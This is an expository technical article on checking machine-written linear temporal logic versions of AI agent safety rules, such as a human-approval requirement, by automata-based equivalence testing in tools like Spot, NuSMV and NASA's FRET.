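# Checking machine-written formal versions of AI safety requirements by automata equivalence

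## Requirements as sets of permitted behaviours

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions such as deleting files or making payments. A typical safety requirement for an agent is "The agent must not take an irreversible action until a human has approved it." English is not exact enough for the software that might enforce this requirement. A runtime monitor, which watches a system as it runs, and a model checker, which searches all the behaviours a system could show, both work from a formula in a logic with fixed rules of meaning. Writing such formulas by hand takes training, so researchers increasingly use language models to write them. Someone then has to decide whether the model's formula is right.

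Wrong formulas can look much like right ones. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) describes a real software requirement for which OpenAI's GPT-4o produced a formula of the form "always, if the mode is valid, the output has this value". The formula parses and mentions the right things, but it requires the output to have that value at the instant the system enters the mode, which the requirement did not. Explaining exactly what is wrong with such a formula requires an account of what formulas mean. The standard account identifies a requirement with the set of behaviours it permits.

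### Traces and temporal operators

The formulas belong to linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for reasoning about programs. They are built from atomic propositions, which are statements that are true or false at each step, such as "a human has just approved" or "the door is open". A trace describes one possible behaviour of a system as a sequence of steps, with the propositions true at each. In Katoen's *Model Checking* lectures (2019), only the atomic propositions of a state are observable. Two runs therefore have the same trace if the chosen propositions agree at every step, even if the runs differ internally.

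LTL joins propositions with the connectives not (¬), and (∧), or (∨) and if–then (→), and adds operators that refer to other steps. In the table, a dash marks a step where neither p nor q is true, and the dots mean that the last step shown repeats forever.

| Operator | Meaning at the current step | A trace that fits |
|---|---|---|
| next, X p | p is true at the next step | –, p, –, … |
| eventually, F p | p is true now or at some later step | –, –, p, –, … |
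| always, G p | p is true now and at every later step | p, p, p, … |
| until, p U q | q is true now or later, and p is true at every step before that | p, p, q, –, … |
| weak until, p W q | like until, except that q may never come if p then stays true for ever | p, p, p, … |
| once, O p | p is true now or was true at some earlier step | p, –, – (judged at the third step) |
| since, p S q | q is true now or was true earlier, and p has been true at every step after that | q, p, p (judged at the third step) |

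Let Aᵢ be the set of propositions true at step i. Then p is true at step i if p belongs to Aᵢ, and X φ is true at step i if φ is true at step i + 1. The formula φ U ψ is true at step i if there is a step k ≥ i at which ψ is true, and φ is true at every step j with i ≤ j < k. The other future operators are abbreviations. F φ stands for "true U φ", G φ for ¬F¬φ, and φ W ψ for (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ. The past formula φ S ψ ("φ since ψ") is true at step i if there is a step k ≤ i at which ψ is true, and φ is true at every step j with k < j ≤ i. O φ stands for "true S φ". A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 0, the first step.

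Everyday English does not always follow these definitions. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) uses the sentence "You have an apple until you eat it" to show how one such translator works, and gives the translation as p U q. Read strictly, that formula also requires you to eat the apple eventually, so keeping it forever without eating it violates the formula. Weak until removes this requirement.

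The past operators do not let LTL express anything new (Danso, Hasan and colleagues, 2026, *Syntax Is Easy, Semantics Is Hard*), but they make some formulas shorter. People who write security rules like them because a monitor can evaluate a formula about the past from what has already happened.

### Safety, liveness and where a trace ends

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a property as a set of infinite sequences of states, and a program has the property if every sequence the program can produce lies in the set. They separate two kinds. A safety property forbids some "bad thing", and the bad thing has to be irremediable: if a trace violates the property, some finite opening stretch of it already does so, whatever follows. Mutual exclusion, the rule that two processes never enter a critical section at the same time, is an example. A liveness property requires some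 "good thing", such as termination, and here no finite stretch is ever beyond repair, because the good thing may still come. (The "bad thing" need not be dangerous. The word safety is a technical one here.)

The distinction matters for monitoring because a monitor can catch a breach of G ¬p at the step where p occurs, but it can never report that F p has failed, since p might still occur later. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For p U q (p until q), the safety part forbids any step without p before q arrives, and the liveness part requires q to arrive. Weak until keeps only the safety part. A translator that writes until where the author meant weak until therefore adds a liveness requirement, which is an easy mistake to make with a phrase like "until a human has approved it".

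Infinite traces suit servers and controllers, which are meant to run indefinitely. For a program that stops, Alpern and Schneider repeat the final state forever. The log of an agent's session is finite, however, and De Giacomo and Vardi's *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* examines LTL interpreted directly on finite traces. The syntax stays the same, but some formulas change meaning. At the last step, X p is false whatever p is, because there is no next step. "Always eventually p" means on an infinite trace that p holds infinitely often, but on a finite trace it means only that p holds at the last step. "Eventually always p" means the same on a finite trace, so two formulas that differ on infinite traces are equivalent on finite ones. Any claim that two formulas are equivalent must therefore specify the kind of trace. Traces below are infinite unless stated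 otherwise.

### Equivalence and entailment

L(φ) is the set of traces that satisfy φ, which are the behaviours φ permits. Two formulas φ and ψ are equivalent when they permit exactly the same traces, so that L(φ) = L(ψ). *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition to grade translations. φ entails ψ when ψ permits every trace that φ permits, so that L(φ) ⊆ L(ψ). Two formulas are equivalent when each entails the other, and Danso and colleagues test equivalence by checking entailment in both directions.

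Testing the two directions separately shows whether a mistake makes the formula under examination (the candidate) too weak or too strong compared with the formula taken as correct (the reference). The candidate is too weak if it permits traces the reference forbids, and too strong if it forbids traces the reference permits. If the reference is F p and the candidate is G p, the candidate entails the reference but forbids the trace –, p, –, …, which the reference permits, so it is too strong. If the roles are swapped, the candidate is too weak. A candidate can also be both. If the reference is X p and the candidate is p, then –, p, –, … satisfies only the reference and p, –, –, … satisfies only the candidate. Each of these traces is a distinguishing trace, and a single one proves that the formulas are not equivalent.

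If a formula is too weak, a checker can pass a system that breaks the requirement, with no sign that anything is wrong. People are more likely to notice a formula that is too strong, because it raises false alarms or blocks acceptable behaviour. GPT-4o's formula about the valid mode is too strong because it rules out behaviours in which the output follows a little later.

Comparing formulas this way assumes that both use the same propositions in the same sense. Danso and colleagues point out that an equivalence test between formulas with different propositional variables is not meaningful. Using the same names is not enough. In *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, a survey of translation into first-order logic (the logic of "for all" and "there exists"), Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) observe that nothing inside a formula makes the symbol "Cube" mean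 a cube and not a room. They recommend giving the translator a fixed vocabulary with stated meanings and then using logical equivalence as the only measure. Without a shared vocabulary, evaluators rely on judgement. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026), which concerns a logic of what groups of agents can bring about, calls formal equivalence "ill-posed" for its task and has a language model decide instead.

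Even a shared list of names does not specify what each name refers to in the real system. Specifying this is called grounding. *GinSign* (2025) reports that, on a set of warehouse commands, an earlier translator got every formula right when placeholders stood in for the propositions, but got 38.8% right when the propositions also had to refer to the right objects and actions.

### Why comparing the text fails

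Much published work grades formulas by their written form. Exact match accepts a candidate only if every token, or symbol, equals the corresponding one in the reference. Edit distance (Levenshtein distance) is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one formula into the other. Tree edit distance does the same for syntax trees, in which each operator sits above the parts it applies to. BLEU, borrowed from machine translation, scores a candidate by the short runs of tokens it shares with the reference. *ARSENAL* (2014), which describes a system for extracting formal requirements from documents, already used an edit distance adapted to formulas.

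Two pairs of small formulas show why comparing symbols is an unreliable test of equivalence. "Not eventually p" (¬F p) means that p is not true now or at any later step. "Always not p" (G ¬p) means that p is false now and at every later step. These conditions are the same, so the formulas are equivalent, but exact match rejects the pair. "Always eventually p" (G F p) and "eventually always p" (F G p) contain the same symbols but are not equivalent. If p alternates between true and false forever, the trace satisfies G F p, because p is always true again at some later step, and violates F G p, because p never becomes permanently true.

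No threshold on edit distance could accept the equivalent pair ¬F p and G ¬p while rejecting the non-equivalent pair G F p and F G p, because both pairs are two edits apart. The same is true of tree edit distance, which is also two for both pairs because none of these formulas branches. F p and G p mean very different things, but they are only one edit apart, closer than the equivalent pair.

Exact match never accepts a candidate that differs in meaning from the reference, because identical formulas over identical propositions are equivalent. However, it does reject some correct candidates. For "No more than one thread can have the lock", Danso and colleagues expected ¬(x₁ ∧ x₂), but a model listed the allowed cases one by one. The model's formula is clumsy, but it is equivalent to the reference if the list is complete.

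Similarity scores can be high for a wrong formula and low for a correct one. Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2025) measured both errors in *Assessing the Sensitivity and Alignment of FOL Closeness Metrics* by altering correct first-order formulas and comparing each altered version with the original. On one of their two datasets, swapping "for all" with "there exists" left the average BLEU score at 0.94. Replacing descriptive names with single letters, which preserves the logical structure, lowered it to 0.49. The first result is directly relevant to LTL, where "always" amounts to "for all later steps" and "eventually" to "there exists a later step".

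A score called "logical equivalence" did no better in that experiment, staying at 0.99 after the swap. Brunello and colleagues explain that this happens because the score removes "for all" and "there exists" from the two formulas, then counts the truth assignments on which they agree. This is not equivalence as defined above, so readers of benchmark tables should check which of the two a column reports.

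The same habits appear in work on signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL for measured quantities. In an example from *RESTL* (2025), the candidate formula differs from the reference only in having z in place of y, so it matches 12 of the 13 tokens and scores 12/13. *ReasonSTL* (2026) compares formula trees and ignores the order of the parts joined by "and" or "or", which removes one source of false rejections. It notes that tree matching may miss other equivalences and adds human checking.

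*Generalized Tree Edit Distance (GTED)* (2025) grades mathematical statements written for a proof assistant, where automated provers often fail to prove that two equivalent statements are equivalent. A tree-based score that agrees with experts about 70% of the time can be worth having there. That reason for using a similarity score does not apply to LTL, because an algorithm using automata can always determine whether two LTL formulas are equivalent, given enough time and memory.

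### Three questions about a formula

Someone who asks whether a machine-written formula is correct may be asking whether it is well formed, whether it is equivalent to another formula, or whether it matches what the people who wrote the requirement meant.

A parser can check whether a formula is well formed, but passing that check is weak evidence of anything else. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) reports that 93.7% of its translator's outputs were well formed and that 86.2% also passed checks for trivial formulas and formulas that no trace can satisfy, but only 27.8% were equivalent to the reference. *SemantEq* (2026) makes the same point about proof assistants, where passing the type checker shows only that a statement is well formed.

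An equivalence check gives an exact answer, but only about whether a candidate formula is equivalent to a reference formula. If the reference contains a mistake, a candidate with the same mistake passes and a correct candidate fails.

No algorithm can take a requirement's intended meaning as input, because that meaning is not a formula. Similarly, Alpern and Schneider thought it naive to hope for a proof that their formal definition of liveness was correct, because "good things" and "bad things" are not well-defined concepts, and they argued from examples instead. Anyone writing a requirement has much the same problem, and the sentence they write may also have more than one fair reading. For example, the approval requirement does not say whether one approval covers every later action or only the next. Two formulas that answer this differently can each fit the English, but at most one of them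 can be equivalent to any given reference.

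## One approval rule for an AI agent, checked by automata

The rule "The agent must not take an irreversible action until a human has approved it" needs only two atomic propositions. Let a be true at each step where the agent takes an irreversible action, and h at each step where a human gives an approval. Even with these propositions fixed, a translator could reasonably write any of four formulas.

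| Reading | Formula | In English |
|---|---|---|
| A | ¬a W h | No action before the first approval, which may never come |
| B | ¬a U h | No action before the first approval, and an approval must come |
| C | (¬a W h) ∧ G(a → X(¬a W h)) | Every action needs an approval given since the previous action |
| D | G(a → h) | Every action needs an approval at the same step |

Five traces are enough to tell the readings apart. The notation is the same as before, and "ah" marks a step where both propositions are true.

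| Trace | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| –, … | permits | forbids | permits | permits |
| h, a, –, … | permits | permits | permits | forbids |
| h, a, a, –, … | permits | permits | forbids | forbids |
| ah, –, … | permits | permits | permits | permits |
| a, h, –, … | forbids | forbids | forbids | forbids |

No two columns match, so no two of these formulas are equivalent. B requires an approval to arrive, so it forbids the trace in which nothing happens. Under C, each action uses up all the approvals before it, so two approvals in a row still allow only one action. D suits a system where h means "an approval is in force right now", but fits poorly where h marks the moment somebody clicks a button.

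Reading D, which requires an approval at the same step as each action, entails C, which requires an approval since the previous action. C entails A, which requires an approval before or with the first action. B also entails A. With A as the reference, the other three readings are therefore too strong. With C as the reference, B is too weak because it permits h, a, a, –, …, and too strong because it forbids the empty trace. Only the people who wrote the rule can settle which reading they meant, and one way to find out is to ask them about particular traces.

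All four readings also omit which action was approved. The English sentence requires approval of *it*, the particular action, but h means only that a human approved something. Comparing the formulas with one another can't reveal this omission because they all share it.

### The same rule in the past tense

A person writing a runtime monitor might prefer G(a → O h), which means that whenever the agent acts, a human has approved at that step or earlier. This formula shares little with A beyond the letters a and h, but the two are equivalent, and the proof takes a few lines.

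Suppose a trace satisfies A, and the agent acts at step i. Then G ¬a is false, so the trace satisfies ¬a U h. This means h is true at some step k, and the agent does not act before step k. So i ≥ k, and O h is true at step i. This holds for every step at which the agent acts, so the trace satisfies G(a → O h).

Now suppose a trace satisfies G(a → O h). If no approval ever comes, O h is never true, so the agent never acts and G ¬a is true. Otherwise, let k be the first step with an approval. Before step k, O h is false, so the agent does not act there, and the trace satisfies ¬a U h. In both cases the trace satisfies ¬a W h, which is A.

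The two formulas agree at the first step, which is all that equivalence requires, but they can disagree later. In the trace h, a, –, …, the past form is true at the second step because the approval has already happened. The formula ¬a W h is false there because it depends only on the second step onward, where the action occurs with no approval before it.

This matters when someone puts one of the formulas inside a larger one. Adding "always" in front of G(a → O h) changes nothing, but adding it in front of A gives G(¬a W h), which is equivalent to D. This is because ¬a W h is false at any step where the agent acts without an approval at that same step. A translator that begins every safety rule with "always" would therefore turn the least strict of the four readings into the one that is strictest about timing.

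### From a formula to an automaton

Proofs by hand are impractical for thousands of machine-written formulas. The mechanical method goes back to Vardi and Wolper's *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Automatic Program Verification (Preliminary Report)* (1986). They observed that for any temporal formula, one can construct an automaton that accepts exactly the traces satisfying it. Questions about formulas can then be answered by analyzing finite graphs.

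The automata are Büchi automata, which have finitely many states, some initial and some accepting, and move from state to state as they read the steps of a trace. Since the trace never ends, there is no final state to inspect. The automaton accepts the trace if some run visits an accepting state infinitely often. Vardi, in *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Linear Temporal Logic*, compares this to a green light that comes on whenever the machine is in an accepting state, with the run succeeding if the light comes on infinitely many times.

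The construction explained by Wolper, in *Constructing Automata from Temporal Logic Formulas*, uses sets of subformulas as states. Each set lists what the rest of the trace still has to satisfy. The transitions come from equations that split a temporal formula into a part about the current step and a part about the next. For reading B the equation is

¬a U h ≡ h ∨ (¬a ∧ X(¬a U h)).

Either an approval comes now, or the agent does not act now and the same obligation passes to the next step. Two states are enough. In the state *waiting* the obligation is still open, and in the state *free* nothing remains to satisfy. From waiting, a step with h leads to free, and a step with neither proposition leads back to waiting. A step with a but not h has no transition at all, so the run ends there and the automaton rejects the trace. From free, every step leads back to free. (Wolper's basic construction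 gives more states than this, because it stores the propositions in the states as well. Moving them to the transitions is one of the improvements he lists.)

Reading A satisfies an equation of the same shape, with W in place of U, so it gets the same two states and the same transitions. Only the accepting states differ. Wolper points out that the equation for until does not force the awaited event to happen, since a run can postpone it forever. The waiting state is therefore not accepting for B, so a run that waits forever fails. For A, both states are accepting.

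A formula can contain several untils, counting each F as an until. For example, G F a ∧ G F h, which requires infinitely many actions and infinitely many approvals, contains two. The construction first produces a *generalised* Büchi automaton, which has one set of accepting states for each until. Each set contains the states where that until is not pending or is just being fulfilled, and an accepting run has to visit every set infinitely often.

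Degeneralisation turns this into an ordinary Büchi automaton by making one copy of the automaton for each set. A run stays in copy 1 until it reaches a state in set 1, then moves to copy 2, and so on, returning to copy 1 after the last copy. The accepting states are the members of set 1 in copy 1. A run visits them infinitely often only if it cycles through all the copies forever, and so visits every set infinitely often. With k sets, the automaton grows by at most a factor of k.

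### Product, cycle search and the use of negation

To compare two formulas φ and ψ, the equivalence test looks for a trace that satisfies φ and violates ψ, and then for one that does the reverse:

1. Negate ψ.
2. Translate φ and ¬ψ into Büchi automata.
3. Build their product, an automaton that runs both at once and accepts only the traces that both accept.
4. Search the product for an accepting state that is reachable from an initial state and can also reach itself again.
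5. If there is such a state, output the trace that leads to it and then goes round the cycle forever. If there is none, φ entails ψ.
6. Swap φ and ψ and repeat.

The product in step 3 must keep a pointer to one automaton until that automaton reaches an accepting state, then switch to the other, much as degeneralisation does. Vardi shows that requiring both automata to be in accepting states at the same moment is too strict. If one automaton is in an accepting state at every odd step and the other at every even step, both accept the trace, but they are never in accepting states at the same time.

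Step 4 is an ordinary graph search that runs in time linear in the size of the product. It also explains why there is always a distinguishing trace short enough for a person to write down and read. If any trace separates two LTL formulas, then so does one made up of a finite opening followed by a finite loop.

The negation in step 1 saves a great deal of work because it avoids having to complement the automaton for ψ, which means building a second automaton that accepts exactly the traces the first rejects. Swapping accepting and non-accepting states complements a deterministic automaton on finite words, but this fails on infinite traces. In Vardi's example, a machine alternates forever between two states, only one of which is accepting. Its run visits both states infinitely often, so the machine accepts both before and after the swap.

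Büchi automata have complements, but the constructions are difficult, and even the best cause exponential growth. The automaton for ψ may already be exponential in the length of ψ, so complementing it could give a doubly exponential result. Negating the formula adds only one symbol, and translating ¬ψ takes about as much computation as translating ψ.

### A against B in full

The algebra comes first. A is by definition (¬a U h) ∨ G ¬a, and B is ¬a U h, so

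A ∧ ¬B ≡ ((¬a U h) ∨ G ¬a) ∧ ¬(¬a U h)
≡ G ¬a ∧ ¬(¬a U h)
≡ G ¬a ∧ ¬F h
≡ G(¬a ∧ ¬h).

The third line follows because, if the agent never acts, ¬a U h requires only that an approval eventually comes. The last formula has an automaton with one state, which is both initial and accepting. The automaton's only transition is a loop for steps with neither an action nor an approval, so it accepts only the trace in which neither ever occurs.

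An algorithm reaches the same answer without insight into the formulas, using automata for A, B and their negations. ¬A is equivalent to ¬h U (a ∧ ¬h), which means that an action occurs with no approval before it or at the same step. ¬B is equivalent to ¬h W (a ∧ ¬h), which also holds if no approval ever comes and the agent never acts. Each of the four automata has a waiting state and a free state. The free state is always accepting, and a run in the waiting state stays there when neither a nor h holds.

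| Automaton for | Moves from waiting to free on | No transition from waiting on | Is waiting accepting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | h, with or without a | a without h | yes |
| B | h, with or without a | a without h | no |
| ¬A | a without h | h, with or without a | no |
| ¬B | a without h | h, with or without a | yes |

The product of A and ¬B starts with both automata in waiting. A step with h ends the run of ¬B, and a step with a but not h ends the run of A. Only a step with neither proposition lets both continue, and both then stay in waiting. The reachable part of the product is therefore one state with one loop. Waiting is accepting in both automata, so the loop is an accepting cycle. The trace –, … therefore satisfies A but not B, which means A does not entail B.

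The product of B and ¬A has the same single state and the same loop. The waiting state is not accepting in either automaton, so the product has no accepting cycle. This means no trace satisfies B while violating A, so B entails A.

If A is the reference and a language model writes B, the model's formula is therefore too strong. The separating trace shows that B requires an approval, which A does not. If the human never approves anything, the system violates B even if the agent behaves perfectly.

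### What the test costs

The number of states in a formula's automaton can grow exponentially with the formula's length. Sistla and Clarke proved in 1985 that deciding whether any trace satisfies an LTL formula is PSPACE-complete. This means the problem can be solved with memory polynomial in the length of the formula, and is at least as hard as every other problem solvable with polynomial memory. All known algorithms for PSPACE-complete problems take exponential time in the worst case.

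The same holds for equivalence. Testing it amounts to two satisfiability tests, for φ ∧ ¬ψ and for ψ ∧ ¬φ, and a formula is unsatisfiable exactly when it is equivalent to "false". Vardi and Wolper's automata, which they set out at length in *Reasoning about infinite computations*, also show why polynomial memory is enough: the search can generate states of the product as it needs them and then forget them, without storing the whole graph. (For some richer logics, no algorithm can decide equivalence at all.)

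These limits rarely affect a single requirement. Wolper observes that the formulas people write as specifications are almost always very short, and that the bad cases are contrived, such as formulas that encode a binary counter. C, the longest of the four readings, has 13 symbols. Bayat and colleagues used automata to grade translations of larger formulas, with up to ten propositions and syntax trees of up to 80 nodes.

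The most direct measurements come from *LTL satisfiability checking* (Rozier and Vardi, 2007), which tested the translators publicly available in 2006 on formulas of increasing size. On random formulas with two propositions, most of the tools that build automata explicitly timed out or crashed before length 60. The two best, one of them an early version of the library Spot, routinely handled formulas up to length 150. Two symbolic model checkers handled formulas longer than 200 in a few seconds.

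Conjunctions are harder to translate. A formula requiring each of n different events to happen eventually needs an automaton with at least 2ⁿ states, because the states must record which events have already occurred. Spot translated that formula in 0.88 seconds for eight events and 2.88 seconds for nine, and the number of states roughly doubled, from 258 to 514.

Checking a whole rulebook at once can therefore take a lot of computation. *Analysing Sanity of Requirements for Avionics Systems (Preliminary Version)* (2015) describes this problem in work with the aerospace company Honeywell. The researchers wanted to know whether sets of real requirements were consistent, and the bottleneck was translating the conjunction of all the requirements into an automaton. They rewrote their tool to use Spot. Comparing one candidate with one reference avoids this problem because each formula covers a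 single rule.

### Running the test in Spot and NuSMV

Spot is an open-source library for LTL formulas and automata, and it performs the procedure above almost literally. According to Spot's *Testing the equivalence of two formulas*, the library converts f, g and their negations into four automata, then checks that the product of f with ¬g and the product of g with ¬f are both empty. From a command line, the comparison of A with B is

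`ltlfilt -f '!a W h' --equivalent-to '!a U h'`

The command prints the first formula if the two are equivalent and nothing otherwise, so here it prints nothing. In Python, `spot.are_equivalent` gives the same yes-or-no answer. Running the two product checks separately shows whether a candidate is too weak or too strong. *NeuroNL2LTL* uses Spot this way, testing each of the two differences for emptiness.

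Spot's web application also has a Compare tab that returns distinguishing traces. *Teaching LTL and ω-Automata with Spot* (Duret-Lutz, 2026) proposes it as a classroom exercise and gives a Python example with two easily confused formulas, G(p → F q) and G p → F q. They differ only in the scope of G ("always"). The first means whenever p is true, q is true at the same step or later. The second means if p is true forever, q is true at some point. Spot produces a trace in which p occurs at the second step and no q follows, which satisfies only the second formula.

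NuSMV, a model checker, takes a different route. Rozier and Vardi turn model checking into a test of formulas alone by using a universal model, a system that can produce every possible trace. For the approval rule, the universal model declares a and h as Boolean variables and puts no constraint on them. The user then asks NuSMV to check the biconditional

((¬a U h) ∨ G ¬a) ↔ (¬a U h),

with A on the left, written out by its definition, and B on the right. If every trace satisfies the biconditional, the formulas are equivalent. If not, the counterexample is a distinguishing trace. Replacing ↔ with an implication in each direction shows which formula is stronger.

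NuSMV represents sets of the automaton's states by binary decision diagrams, which are compact graphs of Boolean functions, instead of listing the states one by one. Rozier and Vardi found this symbolic approach clearly superior to explicit listing for large formulas, but the choice hardly matters for formulas as short as the approval rule.

Adding a variable called seen to the universal model also lets us check the past-time form with only future operators. The variable starts with the same value as h and, at each later step, is true if it was true at the previous step or h is true now. This makes seen equivalent to O h, so G(a → seen) ↔ (¬a W h) tests the equivalence proved by hand above.

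### Sessions that end

On finite traces, such as an agent's session log, the automata are simpler. A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) has exactly one next state for each step it reads, and it accepts if it is in an accepting state when the trace ends. Complementing it only requires swapping accepting and non-accepting states, and checking emptiness only requires searching for a reachable accepting state, not a cycle. Each formula also has a unique smallest DFA, up to the names of its states, so two formulas are equivalent exactly when their smallest DFAs match. The worst case is larger, however, because translating a formula can produce an exponentially large nondeterministic automaton, and making that automaton deterministic can add a second exponential.

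Tool support for finite traces is growing. Duret-Lutz reports that Spot recently added support for LTL on finite traces, with DFAs stored as decision diagrams. Bombardelli, Cimatti and colleagues propose a symbolic method for both finite traces and the safety fragments of LTL. For properties in these fragments, a model checker only needs to search for finite counterexamples.

A and B still differ on finite traces. A session in which the agent does nothing and nobody approves anything satisfies A and violates B, so a monitor that enforced B would report every idle session as a breach. The proof that A is equivalent to G(a → O h) works unchanged on finite traces, because it doesn't depend on the trace being infinite.

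Reading C does not carry over so well. C contains G(a → X(¬a W h)), and the last step of a session has no next step, so C forbids any session that ends with an irreversible action, even one that a human approved a moment earlier. The session h, a is a violation. The remedy is to use "weak next", ¬X¬, which is true at the last step:

(¬a W h) ∧ G(a → ¬X¬(¬a W h)).

The formulas ¬X¬φ and X φ are equivalent on infinite traces, so the original C and the repaired C would pass an equivalence test in ordinary LTL. But session logs are finite, and the two versions of C give different verdicts on the log of an ordinary session. Anyone checking candidates for a log monitor therefore has to run the test on finite traces.

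### Equivalence under assumptions

So far the tests have compared formulas over all traces, including many that the real system cannot produce. Two formulas are equivalent under an assumption θ when they agree on every trace that satisfies θ. The check is the same as before, except that it searches for a trace satisfying φ ∧ ¬ψ ∧ θ, and then for one satisfying ψ ∧ ¬φ ∧ θ. In NuSMV, the user can build the assumption into the model or check θ → (φ ↔ ψ) on the universal model.

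Suppose an approval always comes eventually, so that θ is F h. Then A and B coincide, because F h excludes the only trace that separates them, the one where nothing ever happens. A and C coincide if the agent can take at most one irreversible action in its lifetime, because C adds nothing to A until a second such action occurs.

Assumptions can also make a formula useless. Many logging systems record one event per step, so an approval and an action can never share a step, and θ is G ¬(a ∧ h). D requires every action to share its step with an approval. Together, D and θ reduce to G ¬a, which means the agent may never take an irreversible action. A translator could write D and a reviewer could find it plausible, but the resulting monitor would block every irreversible action, however many approvals a human gave. Bayat and colleagues had the same problem when they applied abstract formulas to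 a robot's map, and had to discard "eventually, blue and green" because the blue and green regions do not overlap.

Standard sanity checks would not catch D's problem. Rozier and Vardi recommend testing that some trace satisfies the formula and that some trace violates it, since a specification that fails either test is certainly a mistake. D passes both tests, even under the one-event-per-step assumption, because an idle agent satisfies it and an acting agent violates it. A more useful test is whether any trace satisfies the rule, the assumption and F a together, meaning that the agent can act at some point while obeying the rule. With D as the rule, no trace satisfies all three.

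An equivalence that depends on an assumption is only as reliable as that assumption. F h is an assumption about human behavior, and it is false whenever a human is free to withhold approval. Giving a human that freedom is the main reason for having an approval rule. Contradictory assumptions are worse, because no trace satisfies them and every pair of formulas comes out equivalent. Anyone who grades candidates under assumptions should first check that the assumptions can all be true together, and should report them with the result.

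### Can the tools be wrong?

Rozier and Vardi concluded that most LTL translators in 2006 were research prototypes, and that many returned incorrect results with no warning. One tool produced automata of constant size for a family of formulas whose smallest correct automata double in size with each added event. When no trace could satisfy a formula, other tools returned an empty file, which the next program treated as placing no restriction, reversing the answer. Rozier and Vardi considered only Spot to be of industrial quality among the translators that build automata explicitly.

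Developers now test translators against one another. Spot's *ltlcross* gives a formula and its negation to several translators, then checks the resulting automata for contradictions. No trace can satisfy both, so the product of any translator's automaton for the formula and any translator's automaton for the negation must be empty. In the documentation's sample output, five translators produce nine violations of this rule, all involving translator 1. Its own two automata accept a common trace.

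This check catches automata that accept too much, but it can miss automata that accept too little. The second fault is more dangerous in an equivalence test, because a missing trace can make a product look empty and produce a false verdict of "equivalent". The program therefore also complements the automata when the result is small enough (by default, at most 500 states and 5,000 edges) and looks for traces that neither the formula's automaton nor the negation's automaton accepts. It also compares how the automata behave on randomly generated systems.

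For a rule as short as the approval rule, a translator bug is a minor worry. A verdict of "not equivalent" comes with a trace, and anyone can evaluate both formulas on it by hand. A verdict of "equivalent" comes with no trace, but running the comparison in both Spot and NuSMV gives two answers from largely separate code. Mistakes in entering the formulas deserve more attention, because a tool given the wrong formula will still give a correct answer about that formula. Rozier and Vardi note that one of their model checkers expected temporal operators before their arguments, unlike all the other tools, and a misplaced bracket can change a rule as much as a wrong operator can.

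## NASA's FRET: checking a translator from restricted English

An equivalence test checks one candidate formula at a time and needs a reference formula that somebody has already written. If people write their requirements in a restricted form of English, engineers can check the translator instead, because every permitted sentence follows one of a limited number of patterns. Once the formula for a pattern is right, it is right for every sentence of that pattern. NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET), an open-source program from Ames Research Center, works this way.

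### From five fields to a formula

FRET's input language, FRETish, reads like stiff English. A requirement has up to five fields and the compulsory word "shall".

| Field | What it fixes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The stretches of the run in which the rule applies | In flight mode |
| Condition | What triggers the obligation | when horizontal_distance ≤ 250 & vertical_distance ≤ 50 |
| Component | The part of the system that must comply | the aircraft shall |
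| Timing | When the response is due | within 3 seconds |
| Response | What must then be true | satisfy warning_alert |

This example, from *A Compositional Proof Framework for FRETish Requirements* (Conrad, Titolo and colleagues, 2022), requires an aircraft in flight to raise a warning within three seconds of entering the hazard zone around an intruder. The component does not affect the formula. FRET selects a template based on the combination of scope, condition and timing, then fills in the names.

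The past-time version of the formula needs two more operators. Y φ ("previous") means that φ was true one step ago, and is false at the first step. H φ ("historically") means that φ has been true at every step so far. FRET evaluates the whole formula at the last step of a finite trace. Let m mean that the aircraft is in flight mode, c that the intruder is inside the zone, and w that the alert is on. With one step per second, the translation builds up like this:

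| Part | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| start | m ∧ (first ∨ Y ¬m) | Flight mode begins at this step |
| trigger | c ∧ (start ∨ Y ¬c) | The intruder has just entered the zone, or is inside it when flight mode begins |
| core | Y³(trigger ∧ ¬w) → O≤2(start ∨ w) | If there was a trigger without an alert three steps ago, an alert has come since, or a new flight has begun |

Here "first" is true only at the first step, Y³ means exactly three steps ago, and O≤2 means at this step or one of the two before it. The core formula has to hold at every step in flight mode, so the result is H(m → core). (The formula FRET's algorithm builds is longer, because it handles the start and end of each flight separately, but it is equivalent to this one.)

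The translation settles two points that the English leaves open. An intruder that stays in the zone triggers the rule once, not at every step. If the flight ends less than three seconds after the trigger, the aircraft doesn't have to give a warning.

### Testing the templates

The 2020 version of FRET had eight scopes, counting the whole run as a scope, and seven timings. The condition could be present or absent, which made 8 × 2 × 7 = 112 templates. For each template, FRET produced a past-time formula and a future-time formula, because some analysis tools accept only one kind. FRET's developers built a framework that checked the pairs in two ways.

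One part of the framework tests the formulas on sample traces. A generator makes the mode, condition and response start, end and overlap in awkward ways, such as a condition that becomes true just as a mode ends. It produced 32,717 cases for traces running from step 0 to step 12, and the developers added 60,000 random ones. A separate program, the oracle, works out the right answer from the template's intended meaning, without using either formula. Suppose the mode holds at steps 0–2 and 6–9, and the response at steps 2 and 7–9. For "in the mode, always satisfy the response", the oracle returns false, because the response does not hold throughout steps 0–2. With "eventually" in place of "always", it returns true. The model checker nuXmv then evaluates both formulas on the same trace, and the framework reports any disagreement with the oracle.

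The other part checks that the two formulas are equivalent. The mode, condition and response become unconstrained variables, as in the universal model described earlier, and nuXmv checks

G(last → φ_past) ↔ φ_future,

where "last" is true only at the final step. The user has to choose a trace length, such as ten steps, and a duration for timings like "within". Three free variables over ten steps give 2³⁰ traces, about a billion, and the check covers all of them.

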